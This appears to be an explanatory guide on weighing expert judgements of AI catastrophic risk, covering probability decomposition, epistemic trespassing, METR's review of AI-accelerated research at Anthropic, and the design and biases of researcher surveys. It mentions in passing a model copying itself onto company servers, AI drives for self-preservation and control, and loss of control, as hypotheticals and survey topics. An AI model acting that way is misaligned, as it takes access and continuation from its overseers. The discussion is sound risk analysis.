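You then talk to two experts. A builder persuades you that progress will be slower than you thought, so you cut the first probability to 0.6. A specialist in testing persuades you that safeguards are much better than you thought, so you cut the third to 0.1.

| Whom you believe | Systems arrive | Harmful aims or misuse | Safeguards fail | No recovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
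| Nobody yet | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 5.4% |
| The builder only | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.6% |
| The testing specialist only | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.35% |

The builder may be the more distinguished of the two and completely right, but has changed the total less. The total shrinks in the same proportion as the number you change, so cutting 0.9 by a third cuts the total by a third, while cutting 0.4 by three quarters cuts it by three quarters. The builder could raise the total by even less, since proof that the systems were certain to arrive by 2060 would raise it only to 6%.

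An expert on one part of the risk question can settle the whole question only by showing that the probability of that part is close to zero. An AI researcher who could show that human-level AI was centuries away would also show that it posed almost no risk this century, whatever anyone thought about safeguards. That is much harder to argue now than it was when Kruel sent his emails.

The calculation also assumes that a company won't deploy a system if its tests reveal a danger. Suppose instead there is a 30% chance that somebody deploys it despite the warning. A dangerous system is now deployed if the tests miss the danger (0.4) or if they catch it and somebody ignores them (0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18), which adds up to 0.58. The total risk rises from 5.4% to 7.8%. The testing specialist's good news now lowers the total by less than before, to 5.0%, because better tests don't help when people ignore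 the results. Someone who understands how companies behave under pressure could now change the estimate about as much as the testing specialist.

Bengio's formula allows for two routes to disaster. His four probabilities are that people will know how to build affordable superhuman AI within ten years (A), that somebody will deliberately give such an AI a catastrophic goal (B), that somebody will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned (C), and that existing defences will protect us (D). All four assume that governments don't change the rules. The risk is then approximately:

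P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the two routes opens, assuming they are independent. If misuse has a probability of 0.5 and misalignment 0.4, that chance is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. If an AI safety researcher then convinces you to lower the probability of misalignment from 0.4 to 0.1, the chance falls only to 0.55, because misuse is still as likely as before.

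Dividing the question can mislead you if you ask each expert about a part in isolation. Suppose controlling AI is equally likely to turn out hard or easy. If it is hard, a system has a 90% chance of harmful aims, and safeguards have a 90% chance of failing. If it is easy, both chances are 10%. An expert on aims and an expert on safeguards would each tell you 50%, and multiplying these gives a 25% chance of both. But harmful aims are evidence that control is hard, so safeguards fail for 82% of the systems that have them, and the correct answer is 0.5 × 0.82 = 41%. The question for the safeguards expert is therefore how often safeguards fail *when a system has harmful aims*, and answering it requires some knowledge of both subjects.

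### Experts outside their own field

Linus Pauling won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat diseases and cure the common cold. When studies found otherwise, he accused the medical establishment of fraud. The philosopher Ballantyne (2019) calls what Pauling did "epistemic trespassing", which means passing judgement in a field where one lacks the evidence or the skill to interpret it.

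Trespassing is harder to spot than in Pauling's case when people answer what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from more than one field. The cause of the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period is one example, since answering it takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. AI risk is clearly another. Ballantyne advises experts who face such a question either to learn the other fields or to give confident answers only to narrower questions within their own. They can also speak conditionally. An AI researcher who says "if a company gave this model access to its servers, the model could copy itself" is still talking about AI, but adding that companies will certainly give it that access is a claim about business.

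Ballantyne says trespassers can defend themselves in three ways. They can argue that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence already settles the matter, or that their skills transfer. He thinks they can rarely justify any of these. The third is the most tempting for AI researchers, because people who are good at mathematics and programming may feel able to reason about anything. Research on learning gives little support to that feeling. In one study Ballantyne cites, Brazilian children who did sums correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school. If people can't always transfer arithmetic from a street stall to a classroom, we shouldn't assume that AI researchers can transfer their skill at training models to international politics.

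The obvious reply is that AI risk spans so many fields that everyone who judges it is trespassing. An economist who says that AI can't be dangerous is trespassing on computer science, and an AI safety researcher who predicts how China will respond to an American breakthrough is trespassing on political science. Ballantyne partly agrees, since he suspects that people must trespass to answer most important questions. The reply works well against anyone who accuses only one side, but if everyone lacks some of the necessary evidence, everyone should be less sure. Ballantyne suggests always having people from the other fields check the answer.

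Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* is less sympathetic, treating Ballantyne's paper as an argument for staying within one's own field and asking who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. This is a little unfair to Ballantyne, who objects only to people holding confident opinions in other fields, not to their investigating them. But the question about boundaries matters for AI risk. Philosophers are trespassing if the subject belongs to people who write code, and so are most of the coders if it belongs to people who have studied catastrophes. Each side can win by defining the boundaries in its own favor, which is a good reason to define them separately for each part of the question.

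Levy and Varley take a middle position in *Mind the guardrails*. They argue that trespassers have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that a justified trespasser must also know whom to defer to and how, which includes taking the existing debate very seriously. So when an AI researcher predicts that governments will fail to regulate AI, a listener can check whether the researcher knows what people who study regulation think. A researcher who does may deserve a hearing even without a degree in the subject.

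### Knowing a field without working in it

The sociologist Harry Collins spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. By the late 1990s he was joining in their technical conversations, although he did no physics himself. He called this ability interactional expertise, meaning fluency in a field's language gained by talking with its practitioners. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work itself. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) make the bold claim that a person who has only talked with practitioners can understand the practice as well as they do for the purpose of making technical judgements.

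They tested the idea with imitation games, in which a judge asks questions to work out who has the experience and who has only learned to talk about it. They ran the games with blind people, expecting to find a point where fluency was no longer enough, and were surprised not to find one. They admit that the claim may still be wrong and is hard to prove, since proof requires people who learned a subject purely through language. A transcript from 2000 shows both the strength and the limits of fluency. Collins argued with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO gravitational-wave project, about whether experiments on a 40-metre prototype had taught the team enough to build detectors 4 kilometres long. Collins could argue competently, but he was relying on a disaffected LIGO scientist's case, and the large detectors went on to work.

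If Collins and Evans are roughly right, it is a mistake to say that only people who write code may judge AI risk. An AI safety researcher or a civil servant who has spent years talking with AI researchers could judge many technical claims well. The same standard applies to AI researchers who talk about war or regulation. Their contributory expertise is in training models, and they would have to spend a long time among diplomats or regulators to gain even interactional expertise in those subjects. Collins and Evans object to people who claim interactional expertise to justify joining a technical debate without showing how they acquired it.

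People can have contributory expertise without formal credentials. When radioactive fallout from Chernobyl reached the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, local sheep farmers knew how rainwater moved across the land and how the sheep lived on it. Government scientists needed that knowledge but were reluctant to take the farmers' advice. Similarly, the people who know how criminals would use a new AI model may include bank fraud investigators who aren't considered AI experts.

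Fluency in the language of a practice also decays or becomes distorted, Collins and Evans suggest, when a person loses contact with practitioners. This is a particular problem with AI because the companies do their most advanced work in secret, so a well-informed outsider may be speaking fluently about last year's models.

### The case for asking other experts

The economist Tyler Cowen made the case for other experts in a 2023 Bloomberg column, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Who are the real AI experts?* He gives the example of national security specialists, who confront serious dangers all the time and have studied how destructive acts spread through a society. He asks how many of them have resigned to warn the world about AI, and says he hasn't seen a flood of protests.

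Security specialists know about misuse and how states respond to threats, but the fact that they haven't resigned is much weaker evidence than their knowledge would be. A specialist who had studied advanced AI and found it harmless would stay in the job, but so would one who had never looked into it, or one who was worried but preferred to work on the problem from inside the government. We would therefore expect no resignations whether or not AI was dangerous, so their absence is as weak a sign of safety as the calm of AI researchers who have stopped thinking about the risk.

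Cowen's more persuasive point is that people's views on AI mostly reflect their prior beliefs about the world, because they have little else to go on. His own are that decentralised societies are fairly robust, national rivalries are permanent, intelligence is not the dominant factor in human affairs, and intellectuals talk themselves into doom too easily. AI researchers have no special authority on these beliefs, since none of them is about computer science. The beliefs also affect different parts of the risk question. Robust societies make recovery more likely, which lowers the risk, but permanent rivalry raises it by making it more likely that some state will deploy a dangerous system to stay ahead. Cowen takes rivalry as a reason for America to outrace China, but someone who shared his beliefs could still worry a good deal about deployment.

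*Against Conflating Expertise*, a LessWrong post, argues that developing AI and analysing its effects are separate skills. It argues that a master mechanic of printing presses in Gutenberg's day would not have been the best person to predict how printing would affect Europe. The post prefers the historian Yuval Noah Harari to the AI researcher Yann LeCun as a guide to AI's wider effects, and suggests that polymaths may be the best guides.

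A commenter asked for other cases in which outsiders had predicted an invention's consequences better than its inventors. The examples given were the internet and nuclear weapons, along with a claim that the novelist Wilkie Collins was the first to propose mutually assured destruction as a civilising force. The commenter was rightly unconvinced, because thousands of novelists have written about the future, and finding one who was right tells us little about novelists as forecasters. Nuclear weapons are also a case in which inventors foresaw a consequence themselves. In June 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists led by James Franck warned that a surprise nuclear attack on Japan would lead to an arms race. They knew from physics that other countries could build the same bomb within a few years, but they also needed a view, from outside physics, about how governments would behave.

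Even if the people who build a technology can't foresee its effects, the post doesn't show that historians can. Harari knows how societies responded to earlier technologies, but he has to rely on someone else to judge whether AI resembles those technologies.

### What builders can see and outsiders cannot

AI researchers at the leading companies have evidence that historians and economists can't look up. They use models months before the public does, and they know how much computing power went into each one and which experiments failed. If the danger depends on what the newest systems can do, these researchers will be the first to know about it.

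The best public test of this argument comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff saw performance data for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and that they interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

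The main measurement uses an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and that date (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

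Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Private data on unreleased models rule out that explanation. Mowshowitz adds that people inside the companies had been saying for some time that progress was accelerating, while METR's own team had not expected the acceleration to be substantial. So on this part of the question, outsiders who discounted what the builders said did worse than those who listened. METR's low expectations also make its conclusion more informative, because people who expected little acceleration would probably have been quick to report finding little.

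But the public can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its staff had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to tell readers when a finding depended heavily on redacted material. Readers therefore have to trust METR, though that is easier than trusting Anthropic's account of itself. METR took no payment for the work apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

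A builder's private evidence still needs interpreting, as a sailor's log entries do. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even the researchers at METR and Anthropic who had seen everything were very uncertain about how to put it together.

A company's staff can also know more than it publishes. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible, but it would have given readers a calmer picture than the private version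 supported.

Builders' impressions deserve less weight than their data, because people who use a tool every day can misjudge how much it helps them. In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's survey of its staff about their use of its model and found that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and METR's previous research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

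All this evidence concerns the pace of progress, which is only one part of AI risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) keeps the parts separate. It agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for acceleration. Mowshowitz expects that if AI takes over its own development as quickly as the trend suggests, it will probably kill everyone. That may be right, but it depends on beliefs about aims, safeguards and recovery that METR's measurements of speed don't test.

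In the invented example, you might raise the chance that very capable systems arrive by 2060 from 0.9 to 0.95 because of METR's finding. That change alone would raise the total only from 5.4% to 5.7%. Faster progress could matter more by leaving people less time to develop good tests. If you also raised the chance that safeguards fail from 0.4 to 0.6, the total would be 8.55%. Anthropic's data on research speed can't show whether that second change is justified, so you would have to ask people who test AI systems how much they could still find out with half the time.

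## Read the surveys for what was asked and who answered

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask for one number for the whole risk instead of a number for each part. The best-known answer comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, Katja Grace's series for AI Impacts. In January 2024, news outlets reported it as a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, but their headlines simplified both the event and the number.

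### The 2023 survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal in October 2025, describes the survey round that made headlines. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues listed about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and emailed everyone whose address they could find. The emails went to 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) answered in October 2023.

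Each respondent got two questions about very bad outcomes. For the first, they all had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance.

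Each person saw one of three versions of the second question, chosen at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the deadline.

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Width of the middle half of answers | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
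| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 20 points | 41% |

The question counted permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so a person who answered 5% may not have meant a 5% chance that everybody dies. In AI Impacts' October 2025 FAQ on its methods, Grace says there is some evidence that literal extinction was only a small part of what respondents had in mind. Some respondents wrote in to mention other disasters.

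The median is the answer of the person in the middle, so about half of the respondents gave 5% or more. It doesn't mean that 5% of researchers expect a catastrophe. Grace (2023) tried to clear up this confusion in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* The mean can be far above the median because a few high answers pull it up. If five researchers answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.2%, as in the first row of the table. If the most worried of them changed 55% to 95%, the median would stay at 5%, but the mean would rise to 24.2%.

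The real answers were about as scattered as these five. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalysed the 1,321 answers and found that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. A journalist could truthfully report the result as 5%, as 16%, or as nearly half of researchers seeing at least a 10% chance of something like extinction, but none of these would show how much the researchers disagreed.

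### The other rounds

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Median for "extremely bad" | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation of labour by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 355 | about 20% | 5% | 2061 | about 2137 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 | 2116 |

The first two rounds surveyed authors from only two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023, authors from those conferences gave answers very similar to those of the full sample, so including more conferences doesn't explain the earlier predicted dates for HLMI.

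The median for "extremely bad" has never changed, but the distribution of answers has. According to Grace, the share of respondents who gave the worst outcome at least a 50% chance rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. The mean for that outcome then fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. This fall is weak evidence that researchers had become less worried, because the means for the two extinction questions asked in both years barely changed (15.7% to 16.2%, and 20.5% to 19.4%).

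In 2019, another team asked authors from NeurIPS and ICML about the same five outcomes. Grace and colleagues report that 524 of the 2,652 people invited took part, and that the median for "extremely bad" was 2%. So even the most stable number in this literature was less than half as large when a different team ran the survey.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024. Grace's FAQ described the results as "coming soon", but that FAQ was still the newest post on the organisation's blog in April 2026. The latest published risk figures in the series are therefore from October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT launched.

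### Similar questions, different answers

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording of the question. The largest one in the AI Impacts surveys is the gap between the dates respondents gave for two milestones. HLMI is when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and "full automation of labour" is when they could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. A surgeon's job is made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better could also do the surgeon's job, and full automation should be possible no later than HLMI. But in 2023 respondents put HLMI at 2047 and full automation 69 years later, at 2116, and the gap has been more than sixty years in every round.

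Grace and colleagues don't know why people gave later dates for full automation than for HLMI. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about full automation came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought of a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a later date.

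A smaller change in format also moved the date. A random half of the respondents were given fixed probabilities and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half were given fixed dates and estimated a probability for each. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away, though random assignment should have given the two groups similar views. Someone who often drives from London to Leeds would give consistent answers whether you asked how long the drive takes or how likely they were to arrive within four hours. The researchers' answers suggest that most of them had no settled forecast and worked out an answer when they saw the question.

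The risk answers look steadier, with medians of 5% or 10% whatever the wording, but they are also inconsistent. Losing control of advanced AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet respondents who saw the narrower question gave higher answers, with a mean of 19.4% against 16.2%. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, and the narrower question also got higher answers in 2022. Mentioning loss of control probably makes a disaster easier to picture.

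The answer format affected these results too. The same people gave a mean of 9% when they divided 100% among five outcomes, and means of 14% to 19% when they filled in a single number. If anything, the first question should have produced the higher figure, because respondents had to assume that machines would outperform people at everything.

Grace and colleagues also cite a far more extreme case from a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues. College graduates gave probabilities of AI extinction nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts this means that AI researchers who write 5% really have a tiny probability in mind, because a person whose real guess was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%. She adds that as far as she knows this effect has appeared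 only once, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more accurate. Her rounding argument is persuasive about what respondents meant to write, but it doesn't show that they would have written 5% after seeing the lightning example.

Across three rounds and several wordings, respondents seem to have held a stable attitude that a terrible outcome is unlikely but too likely to ignore. There is much less reason to think that they hold a stable probability. A median of 5% for both the next 100 years and all time could mean that they expect any catastrophe to come early, or that people simply write 5% when they think something is unlikely but possible. The median also stayed at 5% between 2022 and 2023, while the expected date of HLMI moved 13 years closer. If people would write 5% whether the world was safe or dangerous, the likelihood ratio of that answer is close to 1.

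### The people who did not reply

About 85% of the people invited to the 2023 survey didn't answer. If people with certain views were more likely to reply, even a fairly small selection effect could change the headline result. For example, 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance. If people with that view were 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up slightly less than half of those invited, and the median among everyone invited would be below 5%.

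The organisers tried to prevent this. They paid respondents $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, sent at least four reminders, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, explains that the invitations to the first survey, in 2016, were also deliberately uninformative, so that people would see the questions about extinction only after starting it.

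They also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied in 2023 and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Neither gap seems to have affected the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment much. Researchers in industry and academia both gave a median of 5%, and women, who tended to expect less extreme outcomes, were only about a tenth of both respondents and non-respondents. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply, and respondents who had taken their first degree there gave a higher median, 10%, so the lower response rate in Asia may have led the survey to slightly understate researchers' concern.

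Such checks can't detect a difference in opinion between two people of the same sex, region and employer. Grace's best answer to that problem comes from the respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Fear of AI is unlikely to have drawn them to the survey, and their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. This makes it unlikely that worried activists produced the headline figure. But it also shows that people can answer 5% without having thought much about the subject, as someone who accepts the sailor argument would expect.

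People may also decline to respond because they dislike the survey. In 2024, AI Impacts let people who declined say why, and two of the twelve who gave a reason mentioned something connected with their opinions, such as not wanting to help the case for slowing AI down. Grace thinks it unlikely that as many as 10% of non-respondents refused for reasons like these, and says that even 10% would have a small effect. Indeed, if 10% of the non-respondents in 2023 were sceptics who would all have answered below 5%, and the rest resembled the respondents, 53% of everyone invited would still have given 5% or more.

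She is equally firm that few people quit when they reached the alarming questions, since 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey. This argument is weaker for 2022, when only 73% did.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a rough idea of how strong self-selection can affect survey answers. The organisers of an event on the subject at Harvard University asked their audience nearly the same question beforehand. The median answer was in the 40–60% range, roughly ten times the AI researchers' figure. The audience had chosen to attend, but they also answered more than two years later, picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and saw a slightly different question. We therefore cannot tell how much of the gap was due to selection alone.

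### Objections from researchers who were invited

Scientific American collected complaints about the 2023 survey from people in the field. Thomas Dietterich declined to take part after reading the questions. He doubts that most respondents analyse the risk carefully, and he objected that some questions told people to assume high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. This is a fair criticism of the question with five outcomes, but not of the three extinction questions, which made no such assumption and had medians at least as high.

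Dietterich's complaint about careful analysis is harder to answer, and Grace largely accepts it. She doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable, and she says in the FAQ that it is often better to respond with urgent, more dedicated analysis than to act on the exact numbers. She still defends collecting them, because every AI policy already relies on somebody's guess about the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. That is a good reason to prefer the survey to nothing, but Dietterich's alternative was to fund research into each risk.

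Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. But the version of the question that named a mechanism, loss of control, got higher estimates. A survey that described several mechanisms in detail might get even higher estimates without anyone learning anything new about the danger.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her survey invitation and suspected that other busy people had too, leaving a more junior group. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to respond, but this made little difference to the results. Among them, 59% gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The figure was lower, at 48%, among people who had spent 20 years or more in their field. Mitchell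 also pointed out that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, where people study the technology's effects on society, and these comparisons don't show how those researchers would have answered.

Other critics pointed to the funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research, and AI Impacts has received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little incentive to please any funder, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 reducing bias only to put it back in. She has also written at length about the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. The organisers published the questions and the anonymised data, so critics can check the calculations. All this makes deliberate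 distortion unlikely, but funders can influence which questions a survey includes, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to pay for questions about it.

### What researchers worry about most

In June and July 2024, a University College London (UCL) team surveyed AI researchers, asking "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and letting them answer in their own words. The team chose an open question because, in its view, asking for the probability of extinction treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how varied their concerns are. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses to the survey.

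Only 3% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (11%), followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). O'Donovan and colleagues call the result a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative dangers.

The UCL and AI Impacts results are compatible because the UCL team asked people to rank their worries, while AI Impacts asked for a probability. Suppose 100 researchers all see a 90% chance that AI will spread misinformation widely in the next election and a 5% chance that it will eventually cause human extinction. They might all name misinformation as their main worry. The UCL team would then report that 0% were most worried about existential risk, and AI Impacts would report a median extinction probability of 5%.

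The surveys agree where their questions are similar. When AI Impacts asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, false information ranked highest, with 86% of respondents choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

The comparison still raises a doubt about the 5%. If a doctor told you you had a 5% chance of dying from an operation, you would probably worry about that more than about the hospital's privacy policy. Researchers who see a 5% chance of extinction or something similar, but worry most about something else, may think it is far away or beyond their control. They may also not be very confident in the number. The 2023 answers suggest that distance in time is at least part of the explanation. Most respondents thought the problem of machines doing what we ask for instead of what we want was very important or among the most important in the field, but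 they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on *today* than other problems.

The 3% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting by hand, acknowledges that it involved subjective judgement and that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story". With about 50 categories, no worry could easily get a large share. Another 4.0% of answers went under "alignment and control", 2.0% under "advanced AI", 1.6% under "safety" and 1.0% under "disempowerment", which the AI Impacts question explicitly counts alongside extinction. Adding these to the 3.4% for existential risk could have produced a more alarming headline figure of 12%, more than malicious use. That total is too high as a measure of concern about catastrophe, since one answer could go into up to three categories and some answers were about milder problems.

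UCL's survey was larger than AI Impacts', but a smaller share of the people invited took part. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had AI papers in an online repository and offered no payment. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 people who started the survey. Grace puts it at 4%, which matches the 4,260 people included in the analysis. The fairest comparison counts only people who finished, which gives about 5% for UCL (5,318 people) and 14% for AI Impacts in 2023. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that some self-selection took place. They looked for differences between groups of respondents, but they don't describe a comparison with the people who never replied.

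### Narrower samples and other kinds of question

A 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had 475 respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of them thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce artificial general intelligence. The question was about one route to general intelligence, and a researcher could reject that route while expecting a new method to succeed within a few years. The result therefore doesn't show that three quarters of experts think dangerous AI is a distant prospect, though people sometimes read it that way.

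On another question, 77% of respondents put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing general intelligence directly. That is a preference about what the field should do, and people could share it whether they see a 0.1% or a 50% chance of catastrophe. So neither of the AAAI results can replace an estimate of the risk.

A yes-or-no question also loses information. In a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers, which Grace and colleagues cite, 36% agreed it was "plausible" that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some respondents may call a 1% chance plausible, while others may reserve the word for chances of 30% or more.

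Other surveys differ in whom the organisers count as an expert. AI Impacts and UCL invited people who had published research on any AI topic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* required participants to have either at least two years in a relevant role, such as one at an AI laboratory or a safety organisation, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. These criteria are more likely to select people who have studied AI's harms, but also people who entered the field because they were worried.

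Anyone who asks a chatbot about the risk may be getting the survey results second-hand. Kauk put the first AI Impacts extinction question to 241 language models in November 2026, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of the models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. Their answers certainly shouldn't be counted as 241 more expert opinions. Kauk concludes that they are probably not independent judgements and may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

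### Questions to put to any survey

1. **What would have to happen, and by when?** "Extinction", "extinction or disempowerment" and "extremely bad" are different events, and a risk with no deadline is at least as large as the risk by 2100.
2. **What did respondents have to assume?** If they had to suppose that HLMI will exist, their answer isn't an estimate of the total risk until you multiply it by the chance that HLMI arrives, and add any risk from less capable systems.
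3. **Did they give a probability, a ranking or a preference?** You can't convert one into another.
4. **Is the headline figure a median, a mean or a share of people?** Ask for the spread as well.
5. **Who received an invitation, how many finished, and could they guess the topic beforehand?** A large sample doesn't make up for a biased one.
6. **Did the organisers try another wording?** If they didn't, the answers may be just as sensitive to wording as the dates for HLMI, with nothing to reveal it.
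7. **When did people answer?** The UCL paper came out in March 2026, but its respondents were describing their worries in the summer of 2024.

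## Find out whether respondents have studied the risk, and what else shapes their views

A survey can pass all of these checks and still collect guesses from people who have never looked into AI risk. The second premise of the sailor argument is that most AI researchers are in that position. Testing that premise requires asking researchers what they know about AI risk as well as how likely they think a catastrophe is.

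### What AI researchers know about the subject

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) put this question to 111 people who had worked in machine learning or studied it at graduate level. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% answered. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS. The others included about 100 PhD students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey.

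Respondents rated their knowledge of four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning, on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". The key item is *instrumental convergence*, the argument that almost any goal gives an AI system some reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. People who worry about losing control of AI usually rely on this argument.

| Idea | Had at most heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
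|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem (making AI reliably pursue human values and interests) | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (checking systems more capable than the people who check them) | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser) | 77% | 8% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | – |
| Markov random fields | 41% | – |
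| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% | – |

In Field's survey, 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 37% knew at least a little about it. The other 63% had at most heard of the term. Field's abstract wrongly states that only 21% had *heard of* it.

These results support the second premise, and the way Field found respondents probably led the survey to overstate how much AI researchers have studied the risk. People interested in AI safety are more likely to answer a survey about it, and some of Field's respondents worked on it full time.

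But respondents who don't know a term may still know the argument it refers to. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on the training data. Most people in machine learning do roughly this in their daily work, yet 43% of respondents had at most heard of the phrase. Similarly, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, while 37% knew anything about instrumental convergence. So at least one respondent in seven accepted something close to its conclusion without knowing more than the name.

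The most quotable result is that 78% of respondents agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (the body of the paper has 77%). We can learn from this what respondents think the job involves, but very little about how likely they think a catastrophe is. In the same survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Those views can be consistent, just as a structural engineer can believe that engineers should worry about collapsing bridges and also that newspapers exaggerate the danger.

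### The link between familiarity and concern

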